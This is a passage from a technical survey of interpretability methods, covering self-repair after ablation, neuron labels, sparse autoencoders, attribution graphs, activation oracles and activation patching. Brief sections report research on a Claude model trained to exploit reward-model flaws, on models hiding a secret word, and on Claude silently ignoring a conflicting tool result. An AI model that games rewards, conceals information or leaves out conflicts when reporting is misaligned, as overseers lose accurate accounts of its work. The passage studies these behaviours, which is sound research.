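To measure the amount, they use pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a false partner. Let m be the midpoint of the component's two outputs, let Δ be its output on the partner minus its output on the present prompt, and let v be the value that the experimenter puts in. The dose is

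λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of +1 means that the experimenter has changed nothing. In the earlier example, the component outputs 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. On the true statement, m is 2 and Δ is −2, so λ = v − 2. On the false statement, Δ is +2, so λ = 2 − v.

| Replacement | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| None (the component is intact) | +1 | +1 |
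| The mean, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The partner's output | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −2 | +2 |

Zeroing this component therefore does more than delete its signal. It overshoots the value for "false" on the true statement and doubles the existing signal on the false one. This is why zeroing made the model in the earlier example more confident that false statements were false.

The other methods can also miss the neutral point. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 only if the pair's midpoint equals the average over all the test data. If a pair's outputs are 2.6 and 2.4 and the overall average is 2, the dose on the first prompt is −5, because the formula divides by a small difference. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in their data. Resampling from a balanced set of true and false statements gives a dose near +1 or near −1, depending on whether the experimenter draws a true or a false one.

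They then claim that a later component's contribution follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

E is how much the later component adds to the model's lead for the right verdict. "Own" is the part of E that does not depend on the earlier component's signal, and γ is how strongly the later component responds to that signal. A later component with a negative γ opposes the signal and is called a counterweight, while one with a positive γ passes the signal on and is called a relay.

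A counterweight with own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5 contributes 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 in the intact model, so it reduces the lead for the right verdict. If the experimenter replaces the earlier component's output with the mean, the counterweight contributes +0.5, and if they swap in the partner's output, it contributes +2. The formula gives +3.5 for zeroing on the true statement, but Ahmad and colleagues found that real responses usually level off beyond −1, so the actual figure would probably be lower.

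Now suppose the earlier component adds 2λ to the lead directly and nothing else affects the verdict. The intact model has a lead of 2 − 1 = 1. Replacing the earlier component's output with the mean removes its direct contribution of 2, but the counterweight's contribution rises by 1.5, so the lead falls only to 0.5. This drop of 0.5 is a quarter of the component's direct contribution. It would look as if a backup had become active, although the counterweight followed the same rule before and after.

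### The evidence for counterweights

A single ablation cannot show whether a later component is a counterweight or a dormant backup that switches on, because either one should contribute more after the removal. Weakening the signal gradually should distinguish them, since a counterweight should respond to every small change, while a backup should do nothing until the signal has weakened past some point.

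Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model judged whether paired statements were true or false, and the researchers kept the 478 to 598 pairs for which it judged both statements correctly. In each model they found a core of one or two neurons that accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's outputs with those from the partner statement reduced the margin by which the model favored the right verdict by 53–57%.

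The researchers also searched the weights for what they call directions, which are components whose output raises or lowers the logits of words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake". Most are single neurons, and most of the rest are parts of attention heads. Of the 81 directions that come after the core, 68 responded reliably when the researchers changed the core's dose, and 52 of those were counterweights. The other 13 of the 81 gave no clear result, but the core may still affect them.

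The researchers fitted each line to the responses at doses +1, 0 and −1, then compared its predictions at +½ and −½ with the measured responses. The held-out R², the share of the variation in the new measurements that the lines predicted, ranged from 0.65 for Mistral to 0.91 for Llama.

The counterweights differed greatly in strength. Summed over true and false statements, Gemma's strongest counterweight lowered the right verdict by about 2.1 logits in the intact model and raised it by about 1.1 after a full swap of the core. Llama's strongest went only from −0.10 to +0.04. Self-repair by any single direction in Llama was therefore very small, even though the lines fitted best there.

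The same test on GPT-2 Small used the sentences about Mary and John, with two name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads from the published circuit followed the line, all with a negative γ. The copy suppression head, L10H7, had by far the strongest response. Wang and colleagues had labelled five of the other six as backups.

A head with a negative γ can still support the right answer. If own is 1.5 and γ is −1, the head contributes +0.5 in the intact model and +1.5 when the core's signal is gone. Someone who compared only those two states would naturally call the head a backup that turns on when that signal is removed.

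This is good evidence that much of the repair in these tests was gradual, but weaker evidence that it followed an exactly straight line. The held-out doses lay between the fitted ones, and Ahmad and colleagues report that a slightly curved line predicted the results at those doses better. They claim the law only for doses between −1 and +1, which excludes some ordinary ablations, including zeroing in the example above.

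The evidence also covers only one question with a one-word answer and one circuit in a small model, so it cannot show how repair works when a model writes an essay or fixes a program. The researchers chose the 81 directions because they had legible labels, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about components in general. Their results don't rule out a true dormant backup, which would hardly respond to the core in the intact model and would become active only after an ablation.

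The account could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw. If a random replacement gives a dose of +1 on one draw and −1 on the next, the counterweight in the example contributes −1 and then +2. But Rushing and Nanda took their replacements from unrelated text, where doses would follow a different pattern, and Ahmad and colleagues did not repeat the measurement on such text.

The weights partly predict which components will respond to a removal, which is perhaps the most useful finding for someone planning one. γ tended to be larger when the core's output vector aligned more closely with a later direction's input weights, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. An engineer could use this alignment to list the components likely to respond before ablating anything, but would still have to run the experiment to learn whether γ is positive or negative.

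### Finding backups by removing components together

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) build on the older idea that a backup may be dormant. They prove that a perfectly dormant backup and a useless component can be indistinguishable to any method that measures each component separately in the intact model. The difference appears only after the component that the backup covers for is removed.

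Their method therefore needs a set of components to remove, which the researcher has to supply. It measures the effect of ablating each remaining component twice, once in the intact model and once after removing that set:

score = effect after removing the set − effect in the intact model

The effect is the average squared change in the logits, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigns high probability. Suppose ablating a head has an effect of 0.1 in the intact model and 2 after the set is removed. Its score is the difference, 1.9, which suggests that the head is a backup for the set. A head with an effect of 2 both times scores 0, because it matters equally with or without the set.

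Gong and colleagues removed three name movers from the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 Small. The model's lead for the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals combined.

The score was good at finding those eight heads among the 141 that remained. If someone picks one backup and one other head at random, the backup has the higher score 94.1% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model reached 66.5%. Even at 94.1%, about eight of the 133 other heads would outrank a typical backup, so an engineer should treat the ranking as a list of candidates for further testing.

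The method singles out the backup heads after the name movers are removed, but not after other removals that do similar damage. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage and depth in the network. After they removed one of these sets, the method ranked a backup above another head only about 40% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 94.1% after they removed the name movers. Normalisation does not explain the result, because keeping the divisors at their intact values raised the 94.1% to 98.3%.

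Gong and colleagues also tested whether the backups were helping to preserve the answer. They removed the name movers again but fixed the eight backups' outputs at their values in the intact model, so that these heads could not respond. The lead fell by a further 0.57 logits, only about half of the 1.11 by which the backups' direct contribution had risen when they were free to respond. The drop may have been smaller than the rise because still other components responded.

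The results are weaker outside this circuit. The researchers compared the score with a direct measure of repair in 12 further tests and found a positive correlation in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, an incomplete circuit worked better with the heads the method selected added to it than with random heads added. In five of the eight, the selected heads also worked better than the next most likely heads of the same type, which is a harder comparison.

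### Compression and the size of the model

Operators often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, for example by quantising it (storing its weights with less precision) or pruning it (removing parts of it). In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) asked whether larger models repair this kind of damage as well as smaller ones do. They again used sentences about Mary and John, and damaged the heads that retrieve the right name.

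Their accounting divides the repair into parts:

H = D − R − B − N

H is the harm, or how far the right name's lead falls. D is the direct contribution that the damaged heads lose. R is the release, or how much less the copy suppression heads push the right name down. B is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. The release supplied 0.32 of this and the other components 0.51, leaving about 0.14 for normalisation.

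To study the effect of model size, Gupta and colleagues used six models from the Pythia family, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. All six had learned from the same text in the same order, so differences in training data cannot explain the results. They compared the models at an equal loss of direct contribution, because the top ten heads contribute more in some models than in others. When the damaged heads' direct contribution fell by 0.5 logits, the smallest model's lead rose by about 0.05, while the largest model's lead fell by 0.38.

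Part of the reason is that the smaller model has more suppression that a removal can reduce. In the intact 410-million model, the copy suppression heads take away about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the final lead. In the 12-billion model, they take away only 0.2, or about 5%. Gupta and colleagues suspect that small models overshoot the answer in the middle layers and then correct the overshoot, while larger ones reach the answer with less correction. They followed four of the models through training and found that the overshoot and the suppression broadly rose and fell together, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

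A further experiment kept some heads from responding by holding their outputs at the intact values. The damaged heads lost roughly 0.8 to 0.9 logits in each model. The table gives the harm in logits for three of the six, and a negative number means the lead rose.

| Parameters | Direct contribution lost | Harm with normal responses | Harm with backups held | Harm with backups and copy suppression heads held |
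|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| 12 billion | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

The smallest model compensated for the removal mainly through the release of copy suppression. The largest still had useful backups, since holding them fixed increased the harm by about 0.30 logits. Yet the contributions of all its other attention heads changed by a net of only 0.07 logits. Some heads' responses may have cancelled others', but the researchers did not test this.

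Quantising the retrieval heads to 4 bits gave a similar trend. In the smallest model 55% of the lost contribution reached the output, compared with 91% in the largest, although the share did not rise steadily across the sizes in between. For pruning, repair declined with size when the researchers chose cuts that heavily damaged the retrieval heads, but showed no steady trend when the cuts were random.

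The evidence does not yet support the title's claim to explain why compression hurts larger models more. It comes from one simple task and from simulated compression that deliberately spared the copy suppression heads, which ordinary quantisation would also affect. A model with 12 billion parameters is also small by current standards, and the trend may not continue in larger ones. But the results give a team reason to be cautious about testing a removal on a small model before making the same change to a large one, because the small model may hide damage that would appear in the large one.

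### Where the accounts agree

All three papers find that later components contribute more to the right answer after damage, and that normalisation accounts for little of the effect in their tests. Ahmad and colleagues found that it accounted for 4.5% or less in the cases they checked, far below the 30% that Rushing and Nanda suggested. Both figures could be right, because Ahmad and colleagues measured the difference between logits, which rescaling changes much less than it changes a single logit. They also mostly swapped the core's signal instead of deleting it, and swapping doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream.

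Researchers disagree about whether backups exist as a separate kind of component. Ahmad and colleagues attribute everything they measured to standing responses. Gong and colleagues describe dormant heads that an ablation activates, and Gupta and colleagues count backups separately from the release of suppression.

Much of this disagreement may be about classification. Gupta and colleagues count an effect as release only if it comes from heads they had already identified as copy suppression heads. They would count any other counterweight as backup, so their backup total of 0.51 logits in GPT-2 XL could include many counterweights. The known backups in GPT-2 Small were already contributing 0.57 logits in the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers, the backups' response grew gradually, as one would expect of counterweights.

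The standing-response account looks stronger on that one circuit, because Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal gradually, while Gong and colleagues compared the model with and without whole heads. It still does not explain all the backups, since two of the seven backup heads in the later layers did not respond reliably to the two name movers in the core.

An engineer could find a counterweight by weakening a component slightly and watching what else changes. A dormant backup would not respond to a slight change, so the engineer could find it only by removing the component completely from a copy of the system and then testing the other components. The second method is safer until researchers know how common dormant backups are.

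### Removing one component after another

A small effect from one ablation does not show that a component is idle. In the invented counterweight example, the intact model has a lead of 1 for the right verdict. Replacing the earlier component's output with the mean reduces the lead to 0.5, and removing only the counterweight raises it to 2. Removing both reduces the lead to 0, which leaves the model undecided between "true" and "false", whereas adding the two separate effects would give a lead of 1.5.

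The order in which a team removes components can make this hard to notice. Suppose someone removes the earlier component in March because the loss looks tolerable. In June, a colleague finds an old test in which removing the counterweight improved the model, and removes the counterweight too. The test was correct for the original model, but after the March removal, only the counterweight supports the right verdict. After any removal, a team should therefore repeat the tests on components it had judged useless or harmful, and compare the results with both the original system and the latest version.

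The same check is practical for prompts. The median context file has 39 instructions, which gives only 741 pairs to test, and after deleting one instruction a team has 38 others to retest. Testing pairs would reveal two instructions that cover the same requirement, but not three, because deleting any two would leave one that is enough.

For a component inside the model, comparing its direct effect with the result of ablating it can give an early warning that something else is compensating. If a head adds 2 logits to the right answer but ablating it lowers that answer's logit by only 0.5, something else has made up the difference, and the engineer should find out what before removing anything more. The comparison works best for later components, because much of their effect on the output is direct. An early component may affect the answer only through others, so the model may need it even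 if its direct effect is near zero.

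## Studying a component while leaving it in place

Other components may change their behavior when one is removed, so an engineer also needs evidence from the intact model. Much of this evidence comes from recorded activations or the weights, so collecting it can't break the service. But these methods mostly show what a component responds to or outputs, and the engineer still has to infer what the system would do without that component.

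### Labels and the texts behind them

To label a neuron automatically, an engineer runs many texts through the model, records the neuron's activation on each token, and asks a language model what the activating texts have in common. Showing the language model only the ten or twenty texts with the highest activations is quick, but it can leave out most of the neuron's output. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on one token in 10,000 and 0.5 on one token in ten. Averaged over all tokens, the strong activations contribute 0.001 and the weak ones 0.05, fifty times as much. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when they fire strongly, so this comparison probably exaggerates the importance of the weak activations, but it is still a good reason to examine them before dismissing them.

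A more careful procedure is to sort the activations into bands, from the most negative to the most positive, and sample texts from each. Negative and positive activations need separate labels. A second language model then receives only the labels and some new texts, and predicts where the neuron will be active. Some of the new texts should be near misses, because random texts make the test too easy. For a neuron labelled "the name John", these could be texts about a Jonathan or a Joan.

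A label that passes supports a claim such as "on texts like these, the neuron is active when the text mentions John". Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a neuron's label can change with the choice of texts. They collected the ten sentences that most activated each neuron in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For neuron 221, three datasets each suggested a clear but different label. Its top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, and those from novels described people taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Across four datasets, the neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

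The researchers also tried random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons. Two annotators agreed that a pattern was present in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, but only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. This is partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble each other, whether or not the model uses that direction.

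The result may not carry over to the neurons inside an MLP. The "neurons" in this study are the 768 entries of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a sentence. No nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, as one does on each MLP neuron, so there is little reason for one entry to mean more than a random mixture of entries does. The study still provides a useful control, which is to run the same labelling procedure on random directions. If labels for random directions pass the test as often as labels for neurons do, passing means very little.

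Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing labels on several datasets. For a deployed system, one of these should come from its own traffic. A label that holds only on that traffic may be good enough for now, but the engineer will have to recheck it when the traffic changes.

### What the output weights promote

A label for the inputs leaves open what the neuron does to the output. An engineer can read part of the answer from the weights without running any text. A neuron with activation a and output vector w adds a·w to the residual stream, and the final projection has a vector u for each token. Leaving out normalisation, the neuron's direct effect on a token's logit is

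direct effect = a × (u · w)

Suppose the neuron's output vector w is (2, −1), and the token vectors u are (3, 1) for "John" and (1, 3) for "Mary". The products u · w are then 5 for "John" and −1 for "Mary". At an activation of 0.4, the neuron adds 2 to the logit of "John" and subtracts 0.4 from the logit of "Mary". At −0.4, it subtracts 2 from "John" and adds 0.4 to "Mary". Sorting the vocabulary by u · w shows which tokens the neuron promotes and which it suppresses when its activation is positive.

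The list is evidence of the neuron's direct effect on the output. It is most reliable for neurons in the last layer, which are followed only by the normalisation and the projection. A neuron in an earlier layer may act only through later components, so its list can look like noise even if the model depends on the neuron.

Even in the last layer, the list can miss an important neuron. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies entropy neurons, which have unusually large output vectors but almost no direct effect on which token the model prefers. Weight decay would probably have shrunk these vectors if they did nothing useful.

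Entropy neurons affect the output through normalisation. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and the final projection maps about a dozen directions in that space to almost zero. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those directions, which increases the stream's size. The final normalisation divides the stream by that size, so every logit gets smaller.

Suppose the stream has a length of 6 without the neuron's output, and the leading token is 5 logits ahead of its only rival. The neuron adds a vector of length 8 at right angles to the stream, in a direction the projection maps to zero. The total length becomes 10, because 6² + 8² = 10². The model now divides the stream by 10 instead of 6, so the lead falls from 5 logits to 3. The leading token's probability falls from 99.3% to 95.3%, but the order of the tokens stays the same.

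Removing this neuron would not change the model's most probable answer, so an accuracy test would not detect its effect. But if the operator sends every answer with less than 97% confidence to a member of staff, removing the neuron would let this answer go straight to the customer. The neuron also reduces the training loss when the leading token is wrong, from about 5 to about 3.

To measure how much of a neuron's effect goes through normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced its activation with the mean and recorded the average size of the change in loss. They did this once with the divisor free to change, which gives the total effect, and once with the divisor held at its original value, which gives the direct effect. Then

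share through normalisation = 1 − direct effect / total effect

For 100 random neurons, the direct effect was nearly the same as the total effect. For six entropy neurons, the two differed substantially, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. An engineer can look for neurons likely to show this gap without ablating any, by calculating what fraction of a neuron's output vector lies in the directions that the projection discards. In GPT-2 Small, the neurons with the highest fractions also had the largest shares of their effect passing through normalisation.

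Researchers have found entropy neurons in several families of models with up to 7 billion parameters, so the evidence does not cover today's largest models. They have also found neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. These neurons move the model's predictions towards or away from ordinary word frequencies. A list of their top tokens would contain only common or rare words, so an engineer might easily mistake it for noise.

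### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder doesn't take the model's own neurons as its units. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite each activation vector h as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is how active that feature is. In a common version, training minimises

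‖h − reconstruction‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term in a sparse autoencoder's training loss rewards accurate reconstruction of the activation, and the second rewards leaving most features at zero. Someone then labels the features from the texts that activate them, so the problems with labels apply here too. A sparse autoencoder gives evidence that a feature is present in an activation, but it doesn't show which computation put it there or what uses it.

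Tracing features through an MLP is hard. As Dunefsky and Chlenski explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, a feature is typically a mixture of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. A transcoder avoids this problem because it is trained to predict the MLP's output from its input using only a few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) puts such a transcoder in place of a language model's MLPs and calls the result a replacement model.

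The replacement model lets researchers draw an attribution graph for one prompt. If attention patterns stay fixed at their original values, one feature's effect on another is its activation multiplied by the dot product of its output vector and the other feature's input vector. If the activation is 4 and the dot product is 0.5, the first feature contributes 2 to the second. If the second feature receives 5 in total, other sources supplied the remaining 3. The software package *circuit-tracer* calculates these contributions between input tokens, features, error terms and output logits. It also lets a user set a feature to any value and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe how researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended the method.

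In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a graph to explain a strange answer from Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, features for "ends in 91" were active while Claude read the problem, before it used the tool. A feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's result. Both contributed to the final answer, but Claude attended more strongly to the number it had already worked out.

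An engineer can test this by suppressing the "ends in 91" features, which should make Claude more likely to report 492. The graph can show that the model attended more to its own answer, but not why, because the standard method fixes the attention patterns.

The replacement model also omits a large part of the computation. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a secondary summary of that work, even the largest cross-layer transcoder matched the original model's most probable token on only 50% of prompts. Error terms make up the difference on each prompt and keep the graph's total correct, but nobody can say what they represent. If most of the path from a component to the answer runs through error terms, the engineer has learned little about that component.

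A cross-layer transcoder can also match the model's output without following the same steps. Suppose the MLP in layer 5 detects "Paris", and the MLP in layer 9 uses this to produce "France". The transcoder could learn one feature that detects "Paris" in layer 5 and writes the outputs of both layers. Training encourages this because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for two. The graph will show "France" coming directly from layer 5. An engineer who relied on it might delete the neurons in layer 9 because they seem idle, even though the model uses them to produce "France".

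Whether features help depends on which ones the dictionary contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the models that score answers during training. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had features for the model's individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Giving the agents this autoencoder did not reliably help them find the cause.

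### Readouts in words

Several newer methods translate an activation directly into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, propose the Jacobian lens, which extends the idea of reading output weights to earlier layers. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the residual stream there affects the final residual stream, at the same position and at later ones. They average these slopes over 1,000 prompts:

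J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

An engineer reads an activation h by multiplying it by J, then applying the model's final normalisation and projection. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends, on average, to make the model say now or later. The lens also works on an output vector from the weights, so the engineer can use it to get a better list of the tokens that a middle-layer neuron promotes.

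In one example, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word appeared in the output.

Researchers tested such readouts by changing them. When Claude chose an item from a category, such as a sport, they swapped the lens vector for its choice with the vector for another item. The new item moved into the five most probable answers in 88% of trials. They also split a fuller representation of each item into the part the lens can read and the rest. The readable part made up only 6–7% of the variance, yet swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest. When they prevented the item from re-entering the readable part in later layers, the success rate for the rest fell to zero.

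This is strong evidence that the readable part controls what the model reports, though some connection is built in because the lens vectors are derived from effects on the output. The evidence doesn't cover everything the model computes. When Claude continued a passage in the past tense, it used the correct tense, but the word "past" appeared in the readout only when Claude was asked when the events took place. The lens can therefore miss a component's work even when the model uses it. It also lists only single tokens and doesn't show how they relate to each other.

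An activation oracle answers questions about a model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues train one by fine-tuning a copy of the model on about a million examples. The copy receives a question and activations from the original model, which are added to the vectors of placeholder tokens. It learns to answer questions about the original model's instructions, classify texts, and predict the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

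In one test, Karvonen and colleagues used the oracle on models that hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. They acknowledge that it often guesses wrongly and has not learned to express uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that answers were often too vague to check, and that requests for more detail led to confident but made-up answers.

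Even a correct answer may not come from the model's internal computation, because an oracle could reconstruct the input text from the activations (text inversion) and answer from that. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests for this by training one model to recover the text and giving the result to an ordinary language model without access to the activations. If these two models together do as well as the oracle, the oracle's success is no evidence that it extracts anything from the activations beyond the input text.

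A stricter test uses answers that the text doesn't contain. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, gave them only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", and asked the oracle for that person's favourite food or sport. The oracle was right about 14% of the time for the open models, up from 5% before oracle training, and 35% of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5. So oracles can read some information that is only in the weights, but not yet reliably.

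Activation oracles' answers are more trustworthy when repeated samples agree. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) used a later version of the secret-word test and found that single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left answers to only 19.4% of the questions. Out of 1,000 questions, that gives about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, instead of 466 and 534. Checking for agreement can't catch an error that the oracle makes every time.

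A fixed cut-off can also hide information in an oracle's outputs. On one set of yes/no questions, the original oracle scored 50%, no better than guessing, because it tended to answer "no" to everything. But the difference between its logits for "yes" and "no" ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case 83% of the time.

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, need no questions. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction:

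variance explained = 1 − squared error / squared distance from the mean activation

The autoencoders explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance, so the descriptions missed 20–40% of it. A description can also score well and still contain false sentences. Given a text about Korean historical records, the method named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred on neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true.

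The descriptions are more useful as leads than as findings. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began. The researchers suspected that some training examples were faulty, with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples. In the investigation of the altered Haiku 3.5, agents with the autoencoder could find the cause without access to the training data, which agents with the sparse autoencoder could not reliably do.

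All these readouts describe the residual stream as a whole, which many components contribute to. To study one component, an engineer could compare the readouts just before and just after it writes to the stream. Karvonen and colleagues similarly gave an oracle the difference between two models' activations, and the oracle could often identify the subject one of the models had received extra training on. A single neuron's contribution may be much smaller and harder to read, so the engineer should first try this on neurons with known effects.

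### Turning a component up or down

Between watching a component and removing it, an engineer can change its strength slightly. If c(x) is the component's output on input x and m is its average output, the adjusted output is

c_s(x) = m + s(c(x) − m)

At s = 1 the component is intact, and at s = 0 it is mean-ablated. The usual first step is a small reduction, such as to s = 0.9. If this lowers the model's lead for the right answer from 1 to 0.95, linear extrapolation suggests that s = 0 would lower it to 0.5. In the invented example with a counterweight, that forecast would be exactly right, because both components respond in proportion.

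The forecast fails when something downstream has a threshold. Suppose the privacy filter, which blocks an answer when a neuron for email addresses is highly active, has a threshold of 5, and the neuron is at 8 with an average close to 0. At s = 0.9 the neuron is at 7.2 and the filter works as before, so the forecast is that removal will have no effect. But below s = 0.625 the filter stops blocking. A dormant backup, by contrast, makes the forecast too pessimistic. An engineer should therefore continue in steps down to zero on a copy and look for bends in the curve.

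Researchers can check written descriptions of a model's internal activity by changing that activity slightly and seeing whether the descriptions change to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed how strongly Opus 4.6 represented being under evaluation, by up to a tenth of the typical activation size. The descriptions mentioned evaluation more often when they strengthened this representation and less often when they weakened it. A consistent response like this is more convincing than a single change in behaviour, which could be a side effect of disturbing the model.

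Larger changes have less predictable effects. In another test, the same researchers took a description of Opus 4.6 planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit" and edited it to refer to a mouse. They turned the difference between the two descriptions into a vector and added it to the model's activations. Even when the vector was strong enough to change the rhyme, it did so only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense. Adding a random vector of the same size is a useful control because it shows how much of the change comes from disturbing the model at all.

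Input features can be adjusted in the same way, by moving each value partway towards the average, but a prompt line has no comparable setting. An engineer can weaken "never promise refunds" to "avoid promising refunds", but this gives the model a different instruction, and its response may not fall halfway between its responses with the original line and with no line.

### Directions that work only when someone patches them

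Changing a single direction inside a component, rather than the whole component, can produce an effect through a route that the model does not normally use, even though the smaller change seems gentler and more precise. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov and colleagues (2023) call this an interpretability illusion.

A network with three neurons shows how it happens. On an input x, the first neuron outputs x, but nothing reads it. The second always outputs 0, although the final output depends on it. The third outputs x and does the real work:

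output = 2 × second neuron + third neuron

For x = 1 the neurons are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. For x = 5 they are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5. A researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in the value from the run on 5, but only along the direction that mixes the first two neurons equally. The first neuron differs by 4 between the runs and the second doesn't differ, so the patch adds 2 to each. The neurons become (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

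The patch used information from a neuron disconnected from the output to switch on a neuron that is normally inactive. This produced exactly the answer for the other input, so the researcher could wrongly conclude that they had found where the network stores x. Patching both neurons completely would give (5, 0, 1) and leave the output at 1.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a similar result in a real model, which Makelov and colleagues found using sentences like the one about Mary and John. Patching one direction in an MLP reduced the lead for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the MLP's whole output increased it by 8%.

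Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the cases that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how those directions were trained and evaluated. Comparing a direction's effect with that of patching everything at the same place is also inconclusive. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that even the direction Makelov and colleagues considered genuine had a larger effect than the whole patch. A whole patch can include opposing signals that cancel the one of interest, so a small total effect doesn't prove that the direction is idle.

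Someone planning a removal needs to know whether the model uses the route on ordinary inputs. In the three-neuron network it does not, so removing the first two neurons would change nothing. After a patch succeeds, an engineer should therefore check unedited runs to see whether the signal varies there and whether a later component uses it. The swaps by Gurnee and colleagues also edit only a few directions, so they need supporting evidence from unedited runs. They have some, because in those runs the order of the words in the lens usually matched the order of the model's likely answers.

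The methods support different claims and have different weaknesses:

| Method | Claim it supports | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Automated label | The component is active on inputs of this kind | The label may hold on only one dataset |
| Output weights | The component directly promotes these tokens | Misses effects through later components or normalisation |
| Sparse autoencoder | This feature is present in the activation | The dictionary may lack the relevant feature |
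| Attribution graph | On this prompt, the answer came by this route | Error terms and false shortcuts |
| Jacobian lens | The activation tends to make the model say these words | Misses computation that the model doesn't put into words |
| Activation oracle | The activation contains the answer to this question | Guessing, or answering from reconstructed text |
| Natural language autoencoder | The activation concerns this theme | Invented details |
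| Graded change | The behaviour responds this much to small changes | Thresholds and dormant backups |
| Patching one direction | Changing this direction can change the behaviour | May use a route that is normally dormant |

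## Testing the methods on components whose function is known

All these methods can give wrong answers, which are hard to catch when nobody knows what the component does. Researchers therefore test the methods on networks they have built or changed themselves, so that they know the right answer. They write a program into the weights, train a habit into a model or damage one matrix, and then see whether someone who hasn't been told what they did can find it. It is less clear how well a method that finds planted functions will work on components that nobody planted.

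### Networks that run a known program

*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. The paper compares doing interpretability research without models whose workings are known to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape. A compiled program might, for example, report at each position in a text what share of the tokens so far were the letter x. An MLP can do the first step, marking every x with 1 and every other token with 0. An attention head can do the second, averaging the marks up to the current position. On "a b x x" the marks are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the answers are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2. Whoever compiled the program knows what the head is for and can tell whether a method describes it correctly.

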